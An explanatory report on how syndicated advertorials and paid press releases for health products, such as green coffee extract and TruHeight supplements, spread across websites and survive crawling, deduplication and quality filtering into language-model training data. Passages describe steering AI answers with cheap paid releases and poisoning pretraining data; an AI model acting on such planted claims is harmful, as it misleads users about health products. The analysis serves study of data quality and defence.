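# How syndicated advertorials shape what web-trained models believe about health products

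## What is a syndicated advertorial, and what does it mean for a model to believe one?

A syndicated advertorial is an advertisement written as a news or feature article and published on many websites at once. Sellers of supplements, devices and treatments pay for them to reach customers. The articles can also reach language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train those models on text copied from the public web. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on models' answers indirectly, for example by counting claims in training text or by planting false text and measuring what changes.

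Green coffee extract is a typical product. In 2010 Applied Food Sciences, a Texas company that sold the extract to supplement makers, paid for a trial in Bangalore on 16 overweight adults. A journal article later reported that they had lost an average of 17.7 pounds, about 10.5% of their body weight, in 22 weeks. In February 2012 the company issued a press release whose headline called the extract "Proven" in a randomized, placebo-controlled study. In May, after the television programme *The Dr. Oz Show* had featured green coffee, the company issued another release, which claimed that participants lost weight "without changing diet or exercise". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, later sued the company, and the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) quotes both releases.

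Another group of companies sold a supplement called Pure Green Coffee for about $50 for a month's supply, and advertised it with banner and search-engine ads. According to the FTC, they also set up websites that looked like journalism, with the mastheads of invented publications, such as *Women's Health Journal*, and the logos of real ones, such as CNN. They cited studies in their marketing that supposedly proved people could lose 10.5% of their weight and 16% of their body fat without diet or exercise. Applied Food Sciences had used the same two figures.

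The FTC said the trial supported none of this. It said participants lost 10.5 of the 17.7 pounds during two breaks of two weeks each, when they took neither the extract nor a placebo, and that the lead investigator had repeatedly altered their recorded weights. Applied Food Sciences agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the FTC's charges.

The complaint leaves open whether Applied Food Sciences paid anyone to distribute its releases. A more recent case involves a paid distributor. TruHeight, a brand of gummies, capsules and shakes for children, ran ads with the line "Help your child grow taller!", which the FTC quoted when it brought charges in 2026. The company also made the claim through PR Newswire, which distributes companies' announcements for a fee. In one release, TruHeight reported a "statistically significant increase in height" over a control group. A parenting blog also published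 an article-style review, *TruHeight Reviews*, in which Scarlet (2023) disclosed a partnership with the company in the opening paragraph. The FTC alleged that the clinical evidence behind the marketing was one company-sponsored study of 32 subjects. Stern (2026) reported in *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims* that the order ending the case requires TruHeight to pay $750,000.

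### Advertorials, paid releases and their neighbours

An advertorial is an advertisement that looks and reads like an editorial article and is paid for by the seller or someone acting for the seller. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 186,000 ad addresses over five months from a list of 450 news websites. About one news site in three served ads that led to advertorials with deceptive features, such as fake testimonials or hard-to-find disclaimers, and 44% of those advertorials dealt with sensitive topics such as health products and supplements. The study covered only pages that readers reach by clicking an ad, not paid articles that outlets publish among their own stories. Its results are good evidence that sellers of health products favour advertorials, but they don't show how many syndicated copies exist.

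A paid release is a press release that a company pays a distribution service to publish. People in the trade call such a service a wire service, which invites confusion with news agencies such as Reuters or the Associated Press. The simplest way to keep them apart is to ask who pays. News outlets pay an agency for its reporting, whereas the subject of a release pays PR Newswire to send it out. (From here on, "wire service" means only the second kind of business.)

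Syndication means republishing one text on many sites, usually through an automatic feed. In July 2026, for example, the national sports section of a media group's website carried a PR Newswire release in which TruHeight (2026) announced a line of protein waffles.

Churnalism is news copy that a journalist produces by lightly rewriting a press release or agency report, with little checking. The publisher doesn't have to be paid for it. Lawyers at the US firm Frankfurt Kurnit call issuing a release in the hope of coverage "a time-honored and legitimate practice", and contrast it with paid placements that pass for news.

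In practice these categories overlap, partly because the wire services sell products that fall between them. PR Newswire's brochure *Amplify Your Story with Guaranteed Paid Placement* (2025) describes one in which the company turns the headline and an image from a client's release into sponsored content on a publisher's site, with a link to the full release. The wire service GlobeNewswire offers something closer to a pure advertorial. According to Notified's *Secure Earned Media Coverage at Scale*, the sales page for its "Syndicated Articles", clients can submit a "journalist-style article" with a byline, which GlobeNewswire's editors review and send out for possible syndication. The article may not reuse a press release, and the seller describes the format as more objective and less promotional than a release.

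The Columbia Journalism Review found that Benzinga, a financial news outlet, charged $5,750 for a package that included "review style press release" articles for syndication to sites including Yahoo. Health sellers may pay more or less. One Yahoo story cited a bullish Benzinga video about the company Alfi but left out that Alfi was paying Benzinga for promotion. Someone who reads a syndicated article can therefore be two steps removed from the payment behind it.

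This report uses "syndicated advertorial" for both articles that sellers commission and paid releases written in the style of news. When a site prints a paid release among its news stories with only a dateline to mark it, the release differs from an advertorial mainly in layout, which training text mostly lacks. The report uses the narrower terms where the difference affects the evidence.

### How web text becomes an answer

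To build a language model, a developer usually starts with a web crawl, an automated copy of a large part of the public web. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes the best-known one. Software reduces each page to its text. The developer then removes identical and near-identical passages, a step called deduplication, and applies quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that keep or drop a document based on how useful it looks for training. The remaining text, along with books, computer code and other material, makes up the corpus.

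In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes the corpus as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the average of

$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The quantity shrinks as the model puts more probability on the real continuation. If many documents follow "green coffee extract helps you lose" with "weight", the model comes to predict "weight" there. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to provenance, meaning where a text came from, who wrote it and who paid for it. A sentence from an advertorial counts exactly as much as a sentence from a clinical review unless the developer has chosen to weight their sources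 differently. The model may still learn that the two kinds of text differ, since their vocabulary and surroundings differ, but it has to infer this from the text itself.

After pretraining, a model continues documents. Developers then post-train it to answer questions, first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on judgements about which of several responses is better. They can use post-training to make the model more cautious about medical claims.

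A web page can affect a model's answers by two routes. On the learned route, the page was in the training corpus and left some trace in the model's parameters. A press release from 2012 may then influence an answer, though usually no one can tell which document was responsible. On the retrieval route, the system runs a search when the user asks a question and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model composes an answer from that text. An advertorial published this morning can affect an answer this way, and the user often gets a link to it. If the publisher takes the page down, it stops influencing retrieved answers once search indexes and stored copies catch up, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

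Many chatbots combine the two routes, and the routes interact. What a model learned in pretraining can affect which search terms it produces and which of two conflicting pages its answer follows. (The evidence on how far retrieved pages can override learned claims comes later.) To measure the learned route alone, an experimenter has to switch search off.

### A working sense of "believe"

In this report, a model believes a claim if it does at least one of the following across different wordings. It may assert the claim, for example by answering yes, without attribution to the seller, when someone asks whether green coffee extract causes weight loss without dieting. It may rank the claim as more likely than a competing claim. Or it may act on the claim, as when a shopping agent asked for something to help a user lose weight adds the extract to the basket because of its supposed effect. These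 are all facts about outputs and probabilities, so the definition requires no view on whether a model has inner experience.

Ranking can be made numerical. Let $c$ be the claim, $r$ its rival, and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ a set of differently worded prompts. The score

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(c \mid q_i) - \log P(r \mid q_i)\right]$$

is positive when the model on average gives the claim more probability. The number needs care. Longer sentences and rarer words get lower probabilities whatever their truth, so $c$ and $r$ should differ as little as possible, and even a minimal pair such as "causes weight loss" and "does not cause weight loss" may favour the first simply because people write it more often.

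The condition about wordings excludes several behaviors that can look like belief. A model that makes the green coffee claim when asked for an advertisement is following the conventions of the genre. One that answers "sellers claim it burns fat" is reporting the claim without endorsing it. If a user says green coffee worked wonders for a friend, the model may agree because post-training rewarded agreeable answers. A tester therefore has to vary the phrasing, the user's apparent opinion and the kind of task. If the model keeps asserting the claim across these variations, "belief" is reasonable shorthand.

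The measures can disagree, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. Post-training might teach a model to tell users to consult a doctor while its underlying probabilities still favour the seller's claim, and an agent built on the same model might keep recommending the product.

Advertorials can also contain true claims, so the error to look for is more confidence than the evidence warrants, not belief itself. A model that describes TruHeight's trial as one small, company-funded study is roughly accurate, even if it learned of the trial from a paid release.

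### Why health products are a hard case

Most supplements reach the US market without anyone outside the company first checking that they work. Sellers must have evidence before they advertise, and FTC staff guidance on health products describes the standard as "competent and reliable scientific evidence". But the FTC does not approve health claims in advance. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees labels, requires sellers to notify it of claims about the body's structure or function, such as a promise to support healthy joints, but they don't have to wait for approval.

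Correction therefore comes after publication, if it comes at all. The FTC filed its complaint two years and seven months after Applied Food Sciences' first quoted release, so a web crawl from 2013 could contain the release but not the agency's account of the trial. The FTC sent refunds to 39,977 buyers of Pure Green Coffee in 2025, almost eleven years after it sued. The settlement required Applied Food Sciences to tell its trade customers that the claims lacked support, but the terms the FTC announced did not require it to find and correct copies on other people's websites.

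US truth-in-advertising rules apply to press releases. In its guidance, the FTC counts them as advertising, along with press interviews, social media posts and influencer marketing. It cites a case over a drink mix called Elimidrol, which sellers promoted, partly by press release, as a way to overcome opiate addiction. The sellers paid $235,000, according to the FTC. Under the same guidance, the agency does not regulate independently written articles. If a reporter rewrites a release without being paid, the seller is still responsible for the release, but the new article may fall outside advertising law.

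FTC staff warn that consumers tend to read "promising", "preliminary" and "pilot" as praise for a product rather than as the cautions a scientist would see. TruHeight (2024) used all three words in the release announcing its shake study. A model that faithfully reproduced these hedges would repeat language that FTC staff expect to mislead consumers. Supplement companies have also put "GLP-1", the name of the hormone that drugs such as Ozempic imitate, on their products. Experts quoted in PBS News' *In the gray world of GLP-1 supplements online, health experts urge caution* (2025) consider this potentially deceptive. Software that searches a corpus for explicit false statements would miss a claim implied only by a name.

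Disclosure rules apply even when every product claim in an advertorial is true, because the FTC treats an ad that passes for independent journalism as deceptive. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* recounts that the agency took this position in 1967 over a newspaper column that promoted restaurants, and suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" nearby in clear type. The agency added that an ad might copy a news article so exactly that no caption would help. In a 2011 case, it alleged deception even though some of the fake news pages had "Advertorial" in small print along the top border.

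FTC staff recommend that businesses running ads that resemble the content around them use plain labels such as "Paid Advertisement", close to the headline. They discourage "Promoted", which readers may take for the publisher's endorsement, and advise advertisers to keep the label when others republish the ad. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it addresses labels meant for human readers. A border or background shading may help a person recognise an ad, but it is lost when software extracts the text. A written label beside the headline is more likely to reach the training corpus, provided each site that republishes the ad includes it.

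British law is stricter about the claims themselves. According to the consumer organisation Which?, a company can make a specific health claim for a supplement only if a government register lists it as approved or on hold. One rejected claim on the register is that green coffee reduces the absorption of sugar from the gut. In late 2025 Which? still found an eBay listing that promised green coffee bean "decreases the absorption of carbohydrates", and its wider survey led retailers to remove more than 50 weight-loss listings. *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds* (Nicolle, 2026) reports that the UK's advertising regulator has since found supplement ads often break its rules. The register has evidently not kept bad claims off the British web, but it gives anyone who audits a corpus or a model an official list to compare claims with. The US has no equivalent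 for the structure and function claims that supplement marketing relies on.

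## How does one paid release become hundreds of web pages?

A seller usually writes the text, or gets a public relations agency or an affiliate (a marketer who earns a commission on each sale) to write it. The author uploads the text to a wire service and pays a fee. The wire service adds a dateline containing its own name, such as "/PRNewswire/", and a closing line that names the client as the source. It then sends the release to newsrooms, where journalists decide whether to use it. It also feeds the release to partner websites, whose software inserts the text into their page designs, usually without an editor choosing it. Other sites can copy or rewrite any of these pages.

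The feeds turn one release into hundreds of pages. The agency Axia tells clients in *MediaReach, commerical newswire syndication for news releases* that PR Newswire can pass a release to "up to 5,000 supplemental websites" under content agreements. The partner sites presumably get free pages on which to sell advertising. They include outlets that most readers would think of as local media. The business subdomain of the *Mammoth Times*, a local newspaper, carried an ordinary corporate announcement from Bone Health Technologies (2022) about trial results for a belt meant to strengthen bone. The radio station AM 590 The Answer ran another, in which the vitamin brand Nature Made (2025) reported its rankings in a magazine survey.

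### What a release costs

ACCESS Newswire's *Press Release Distribution* lists 2026 prices from $475 for the company's budget plan to $1,205 for its fullest US plan. The company advertises more than 500 outlets and says most releases go out within two to four hours. If the outlet count is right, each copy costs about $2.40 on the most expensive plan. A competitor's price list, Newswire's *Get National Media Exposure Starting Today*, starts at $399 for two outlets, including the news site Digital Journal. The $659 option adds AP News, the Associated Press's website, and the $965 option adds Yahoo and the television group Nexstar.

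Bulk buyers pay much less per release. Fit Small Business' *7 Best Press Release Distribution Services for Small Businesses in 2026* lists packages from the wire service EIN Presswire at $149, $499 and $999. Flour, writing for the PR software company Prezly, says the largest contains 15 releases. That works out to about $67 each.

All the copy counts come from businesses that sell distribution, and they don't all count the same thing. A newsroom that receives a release may not publish it. Newswire's estimate of 150 to 200 million monthly readers for its top package describes the audience of the sites, and most of those people will never see a given release. The wire service eReleases says its rival EIN Presswire relies on aggregator sites that publish automatically and that "virtually nobody" looks at. eReleases has an interest in saying so. Even if it is right, a crawler can copy a page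 that nobody reads, so the criticism matters more to a client who wants readers than to a developer collecting training text.

The sellers also charge for the appearance of editorial approval. Newswire tells customers that being picked up by well-known sites "means more than just exposure — it means credibility". It supports this with a figure for how many consumers trust earned media (coverage an outlet chooses to give) over advertising, although the customer is buying the placement. ACCESS Newswire says its staff review every release before distribution. It also offers an automated check that flags unclear or promotional wording, formatting problems and missing elements. The company doesn't say that anyone checks health claims against the evidence.

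*How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that a writer paid about US$80 for a release that called their book on search engine optimisation, *Get Found*, "bestselling". Hundreds of sites published the release, including those of the Associated Press, Yahoo and the *Globe and Mail*, so each copy cost at most about 40 cents. When the marketing consultant Edward Sturm searched for bestselling books on the subject, Google's AI-written summary recommended *Get Found* and cited the copies as evidence.

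Sturm, who teaches businesses how to influence such systems, told the reporter that syndication services employ fact checkers, who catch egregious lies. Google said it has "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and has already acted against low-quality lists that promote particular brands. A single search on one day can't show how often the trick works. The case is stronger evidence of how claims spread, because a paid release carried the word "bestselling" to those sites and nothing in the account suggests that any of them checked it.

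A seller can also buy an article directly from a publisher, for example through Benzinga's $5,750 package. But ACCESS Newswire and Newswire both list Benzinga as a destination, so a company can get its text onto the same site for far less by paying for an ordinary release.

### One product, copied five times

TruHeight's height supplements for children make a good test case because the FTC has acted against the claims and the company's releases are easy to follow from site to site. In its complaint against the company behind the brand, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, the FTC alleged that TruHeight falsely told customers that clinical tests prove its products make children taller. In the agency's view, the 32-person study was too small and too short, lacked proper randomization, did not control for sleep or nutrition, and tested only one of the products. The FTC listed social media, search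 ads, email and the company's website as advertising channels. It did not list press releases, but TruHeight made the same kind of claim in them.

The claim was circulating before the first of these releases. In NutraIngredients' *Q&A* (2023), a trade-press interview, a TruHeight co-founder said that clinicians had reported a statistically significant increase in height over a control group, and gave the figure 86. In February 2024, TruHeight used nearly the same sentence in a paid release, changing the figure to "over 86%", and described its supplements as "clinically proven". TruHeight did not give the number of children in the trial.

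TruHeight gave more detail in its December 2024 release about the protein shake. Children who drank the shake grew 2.94 cm in six months, compared with 2.23 cm in the control group, a difference of 0.71 cm, or 32%. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the difference fell to 0.281 cm. Both releases describe a six-month pilot trial that measured a marker called collagen X, so they probably refer to the same study. Neither difference is close to 86%, though. TruHeight may have meant another measure in February, but it didn't name one.

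Five sites republished or rewrote TruHeight's releases. VBData, a Chinese website, carried TruHeight's February 2024 announcement, and the trade site Ingredients Insight took the December text from TruHeight. The *La Grande Observer*, an Oregon newspaper, published a release in which TruHeight (2025) announced that a survey had ranked it first among growth supplements recommended by pediatricians. The brokerage Webull carried an August 2026 release in which TruHeight (2026) described itself as the top-selling children's supplement brand on TikTok Shop. Chain Drug Review rewrote that release as *TruHeight named the #1-selling kids supplement brand on TikTok Shop*. The table compares only the articles' text, so it would miss a label in an image or a sidebar.

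| Site | Release | Changes to the text | Signs of its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBData | TruHeight, February 2024 | Adds a Chinese translation and repeats some lines | Credit to PR Newswire and source line; no "paid" label |
| Ingredients Insight | TruHeight, December 2024 | Drops the study overview and the disclaimer | No PRNewswire tag, source line or "paid" label |
| *La Grande Observer* | TruHeight, March 2025 | None of substance | PRNewswire tag, source line and link to the original; no "paid" label |
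| Webull | TruHeight, August 2026 | None of substance | PRNewswire tag, source line and link to the original; no "paid" label |
| Chain Drug Review | Chain Drug Review, August 2026 | Lightly rewrites the opening | PRNewswire tag gone from the dateline; "According to the company" added |

None of the four near-verbatim copies has "paid", "sponsored" or "advertisement" in the article. Three name PR Newswire, and an informed reader can tell from this that the text is a company announcement. Other readers may not realise this, because the name appears in the dateline, where newspapers name news agencies. TruHeight's original releases had no "paid" label in their text either, so the sites could drop only weaker signs of origin. The disclosure in Scarlet's blog review is harder to leave out, because anyone who copies the opening paragraph copies it too.

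The Ingredients Insight copy omits the most. It keeps the claim of a statistically significant increase, the growth figures, a pediatrician's endorsement and the stray square brackets that TruHeight left around its co-founder's name. But it ends before the study overview, which gave the sample size of 32 and explained that the control group just followed its usual diet. It also omits the statement that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claims. The words "pilot" and "preliminary" remain, but a reader of this version alone couldn't tell how small the trial was.

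The VBData version is longer than the release. Its English part contains the phrase "clinically proven" four times, compared with twice in the release, apparently because the feed picked up pull quotes that PR Newswire offers for sharing on social media. The Chinese translation then repeats the claims and drops the PRNewswire tag from the dateline, so its readers have to rely on the credit at the top of the page and the source line at the bottom to see where the text came from.

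Old copies can also stay online after the basis for a claim is out of date. TruHeight's survey release of March 2025 ended with a note that the pediatrician ranking was valid through March 12, 2026. The *La Grande Observer* printed the note, but the headline doesn't include the expiry date. In August 2026 TruHeight was again calling itself the "#1 Pediatrician-Recommended" brand, this time without citing a survey. It may have commissioned a newer one.

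By then the FTC had finalised its case. The settlement it announced in April included a $4 million judgment, partly suspended because the company and its founders could not pay the full amount, and restricted future health claims and customer reviews. The announced terms did not cover copies of old releases on other sites. Webull carried the August release about six weeks after the FTC issued its complaint, and neither the release nor Webull's copy mentions the case. In the release, TruHeight's co-founder Justin Rapoport credited the company's growth to "real creators and real families sharing their experiences". The FTC had alleged that employees wrote some of the reviews on TruHeight's website and that the company bought about 176 fake social media profiles.

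Rewriting a release sometimes adds the missing context. BriefGlance's *TruHeight Hits Target Shelves Amid Scrutiny Over Growth Claims* reused a quotation from a release about the company's arrival in Target stores, then reported the regulatory action. NutraIngredients, which had printed the 86 figure in 2023, covered the case in *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026), where co-founder Eden Stelmach said the company had "always aimed to ground our products and messaging in scientific research". The outlet's original claim and its correction are on separate pages, so someone who collects one may not collect the other.

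### When journalists do the copying

Churnalism reaches outlets that would never run an unedited feed in their news pages. The best-known measurement is in *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a Cardiff University study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues. It covered two weeks of domestic news from 2006, one in March and one in April, with 2,207 items from the *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Times*, *Daily Telegraph* and *Daily Mail*, and 402 from radio and television. For each story, the researchers searched for press releases, other PR material and news agency copy on the same subject, then judged how much of the story came from that material.

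In the newspapers, 19% of stories came wholly or mainly from PR material, and nearly half came wholly or mainly from agency copy or other media. Overall, 60% of newspaper stories relied wholly or mainly on such ready-made text, and only 12% showed no sign of it. Among broadcast stories, 34% relied wholly or mainly on ready-made material.

Health, a category that also included the natural world, had the highest share of stories drawn wholly or mainly from PR, at 37%. For example, a *Daily Mail* article about a hay fever vaccine reproduced a release from the drug company Cytos and added no original material. The health editor of the *Times* told the researchers, "We are 'churning' (out) stories today, not writing them."

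Readers had little chance of noticing how much of the text came from agencies, because newspapers credited an agency for only 1% of stories, while 72% carried a named journalist's byline. PR material often travelled through the agencies too. Among 259 stories that seemed to come wholly from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy. A company's claim can therefore pass through an agency reporter to a newspaper and appear under a byline, with no mention of the company's release.

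Lewis and colleagues also looked separately at 112 newspaper articles built on specific factual claims and found no corroboration in 70% of them. They attributed much of this to workload, since national newspapers were producing about three times as much copy as twenty years earlier with roughly the same number of staff.

The PR figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only material they could trace. Another 13% of newspaper stories looked like PR, but the researchers couldn't find the source. But PR in this study includes statements from the police, universities and government departments, and businesses supplied only 38% of the PR material that newspapers used. The data are twenty years old and come from five British papers. They support the general point that editors remove the signs of a text's origin, but they don't provide a rate for supplement releases on today's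 web.

*Topline Results Announced from Trial of Non-Pharmacological Treatment for Osteopenia*, an article in the Endocrine Society's magazine Endocrine News, lightly rewrites the company's release about the bone-strengthening belt and keeps whole sentences of it. The release called patients' use of the belt "an excellent result for a home-use device", but the article gives the usage figure without the praise. This change makes the article more accurate in tone and also harder to recognise as a company's text.

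### What supplement releases leave out

Copying a release does less harm if the release is accurate. Researchers who check releases against the underlying studies often look for spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) defines spin as reporting strategies, intentional or not, that emphasise a treatment's benefits. *Curbing exaggerated reporting* (Rhodes, 2015) describes a comparison of 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the original papers and the resulting news. Many of the exaggerations in the news had come from the releases, so a journalist could have misled readers just by copying a release faithfully.

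The closest evidence on supplements is *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations*, by Wang, Gamble and colleagues (2014). They collected 47 releases in which three US industry and advocacy groups responded to 46 newly published clinical studies. Most came from the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association for supplement makers. For comparison, they collected 91 releases and news stories about the same studies from journals, the US National Institutes of Health and news organisations. Two reviewers gave each response one point for every spin technique it used from a checklist, which included techniques that exaggerate a benefit and techniques that play down a harm or a lack of effect.

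Every industry response contained some spin, compared with 55% of the other responses. The median spin score was 6 for industry responses and 0.5 for the others. Most of the spin was defensive, because most of the studies were unfavorable to the products. When a study found no effect, 97% of industry responses still supported taking the supplement, compared with 16% of the others. When a study found harm, 93% of industry responses still supported taking it, and none of the others did.

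The industry groups achieved much of this by omission:

| Share of responses that | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|
| gave the study's sample size | 34% | 96% |
| identified the outcomes studied | 62% | 100% |
| quoted one of the study's investigators | 0% | 91% |
| quoted an industry employee | 100% | 11% |

None of the 14 industry responses to studies that found harm gave the number of participants. When a study found a benefit, the same groups gave the number in six of eight cases and named the outcome in all eight. They evidently knew how to report a trial in full and did so more often when the result helped them.

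Those eight responses are the most relevant part of the study for advertorials, since a seller normally publicises results that favour its product. They contained more exaggeration than the outside coverage, with a median score of 3.3 against 0.5, but eight is a very small sample. The groups were also commenting on other people's research, mostly large studies in prominent journals. A company announcing its own pilot trial has more control over what the public learns, and there may be no independent coverage to compare with its release. The reviewers could also tell where each text came from, although they agreed well with each other.

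Wang and colleagues then searched six supplement trade websites for the releases. They found 148 news stories that cited the releases or repeated them word for word, covering 42 of the 46 studies. The median study had three such stories, and the most heavily covered had ten. These counts are lower than the hundreds of copies that wire services advertise, but they include only articles the researchers found on those six sites.

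## How much of this text survives crawling and filtering?

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, so hundreds of published copies don't mean hundreds of copies in a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one recent pipeline step by step. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built the Olmo 3 language models and released their training data. Its developers began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents collected up to the end of 2024. Filtering and deduplication cut these to 9.7 billion. Of the original documents, about one in 80 (3.15 billion) contributed at least one token to the final pretraining mix.

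An advertorial probably has better odds than that, because the discards included pages in other languages, fragments, spam and repeat crawls of the same page. Only one copy of an advertorial also has to survive for its claims to enter the corpus. The table follows the Olmo 3 steps. Its last column is inferred from how each step works, not measured.

| Step | Documents left | Likely effect on an advertorial |
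|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | Keeps the article, may lose a label outside it |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion | Passes most ordinary English articles |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | Reduces identical copies to one |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | Removes many of the remaining copies, but keeps real rewrites |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Cuts company boilerplate from most releases |
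| Quality scoring and mixing | 3.15 billion | Depends on the style of the article |

### Why ads vanish and advertorials stay

Most banner ads never reach the filters. They are programmatic, meaning an advertising network picks them by automatic auction while the page loads. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it and doesn't run the scripts that fetch the ads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from a late-2025 crawl. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 0.15% were image banners without text, and the rest were signals the researchers couldn't classify. They found no text ads.

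Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of the ad units were frames from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the host page's text. Another 5.6% put text directly into the page, but it was all either Google's suggested topics or stray computer code, and none came from an advertiser.

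Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles from this test because publishers control them and an outsider would struggle to place them on enough sites. The result therefore isn't direct evidence about advertorials, and the reason that ads vanish mostly doesn't apply to them. An advertorial is normally the main text of its page and arrives in the HTML that the server sends. There are likely exceptions, because if a partner site loads its paid releases through a script or a frame, those copies would disappear just as ads do. The deceptive advertorials that Papadogiannakis and colleagues reached by following ads are ordinary web pages, but a crawler that can't see the ad would need some other link to find them.

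A crawl's contents also depend on which sites allow crawlers. Many sites keep them out with robots.txt (a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit), traffic limits or legal agreements. A publisher that sells its journalism has a reason to block crawlers, while a company that has paid to spread a release does not. If reputable health publishers block crawlers more often than promotional sites do, the corpus will have shifted towards promotion before any filter runs.

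The effect on syndicated copies is harder to predict. A newspaper that blocks a crawler from its whole site also blocks it from the paid releases hosted there. The copies that reach the corpus would then come mainly from aggregators, brokerages and the wire services' own sites, where the surrounding content may make it clearer that the text is a company announcement.

### What happens to a "sponsored" label

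The Olmo 3 developers used a program called Resiliparse to separate each page's text from its menus and other elements. Graf and colleagues replaced readers' comments on crawled pages with their own text, then ran the same program on those pages. It kept 71.9% of the replacements and dropped the rest, although visitors to the pages would see all of them.

Labels may be removed too, since they also tend to sit at the edge of an article, but the figure doesn't apply to them directly. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and a label may have only two. A written label close to the headline still has the best chance of surviving, while one in a page header or sidebar may be removed along with the menus.

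Deduplication can then remove a label that extraction kept. For *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the same institute, the developers deleted exact repeats of whole paragraphs, which removed 18.7% of the paragraphs left after they had dropped repeated web addresses. They gave the example of a byline that appears under every article by the same author. A separate line reading "Sponsored content" would also repeat across thousands of pages, and so would the standard statement that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated a supplement's claims, if it had its own paragraph. Such a rule would delete both from nearly every page but leave the claims.

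Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, warned that attribution text often recurs across documents, so removing repeats could strip out only the attribution and a model would learn the content without it.

The method in *Olmo 3* is less likely to remove short labels. It removes a repeated passage only if the passage is at least 500 bytes long, or roughly 80 words, and it leaves at least one occurrence in the corpus. A two-word label is too short to be removed on its own, but the software also deletes short passages between two longer repeats. The "About the company" paragraph at the end of many releases can easily be long enough to be removed. Because that paragraph identifies the seller, removing it makes the remaining text look a little more like independent reporting.

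### Filters that respond to style

*Olmo 3* next applies simple rules that drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols, and pages with a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases. A language classifier then removes documents without English text. Together these steps discarded 84.6% of the documents.

A typical paid release should pass these filters. The TruHeight release in the *La Grande Observer*, for example, is ordinary edited English on a newspaper's website. The bilingual VBData copy is more likely to be removed, because Graf and colleagues' version of the language step required a page to have an estimated probability of being English above 0.65. The blocklist might also catch some invented news sites like those that sold Pure Green Coffee, but it is less likely to include a local paper.

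The effect of quality scoring is harder to predict. The Olmo 3 developers trained a small classifier to tell ordinary web pages from preferred text, which was mostly answers to instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum. The classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble this preferred text and doesn't check their claims against evidence. An advertorial that clearly explains how bones grow might therefore score higher than a release full of trademark signs and quotations from executives.

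Older evidence suggests that filters of this general kind can miss harmful content. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) scored a sample of Common Crawl pages by how predictable they were to a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Pages with a lot of sexual vocabulary made up 0.08% of the top third and 1.98% of the bottom third. The score separated those pages fairly well but not hate speech, which one detector flagged in 5.77% of the top third and 5.66% of the bottom third. False health claims are a different problem, but they can also appear in fluent prose.

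### Which kinds of page get through

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured how quality filters affect different kinds of page. The researchers used a large language model, and then smaller classifiers trained to imitate it, to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and format. They then applied two quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, while the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The Olmo 3 classifier follows the DCLM recipe with some additions.

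| Share of the text | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Organisational news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicles (articles in the form of a list) | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Health, in any format | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

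The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15%. Combined with the published category shares, this implies that FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 11% of organisational news and 33% of health pages, while DCLM kept under 3% and about 18%. A DCLM-style filter therefore removes most press releases, but both filters keep health pages at a rate above the overall 15%. The published shares don't show how much text that is both a press release and about health survives.

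These figures also don't show the share of advertorials, because Wettig and colleagues have no category for paid articles. "Organisational news" includes announcements by universities and government agencies, and it misses any advertorial that the classifier put in another category. The classifier uses a page's address and text, so it could label a paid release on a newspaper's website as a news article, a paid ranking of supplements as a listicle, and a sponsored review like Scarlet's as a personal blog. DCLM slightly increased the share of personal blogs and left the share of listicles unchanged, so advertorials in those forms may survive filtering more often than open press releases.

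A company's announcement about a supplement might not even be labeled as health, because the topic guidelines put corporate communication and marketing under finance and business, a topic that both filters reduce. The label matters for Olmo 3 because its developers ranked pages by quality score within each topic and did not sort them by format. A supplement press release labeled as health is therefore ranked against other health pages, and its format matters only if it affects the quality score.

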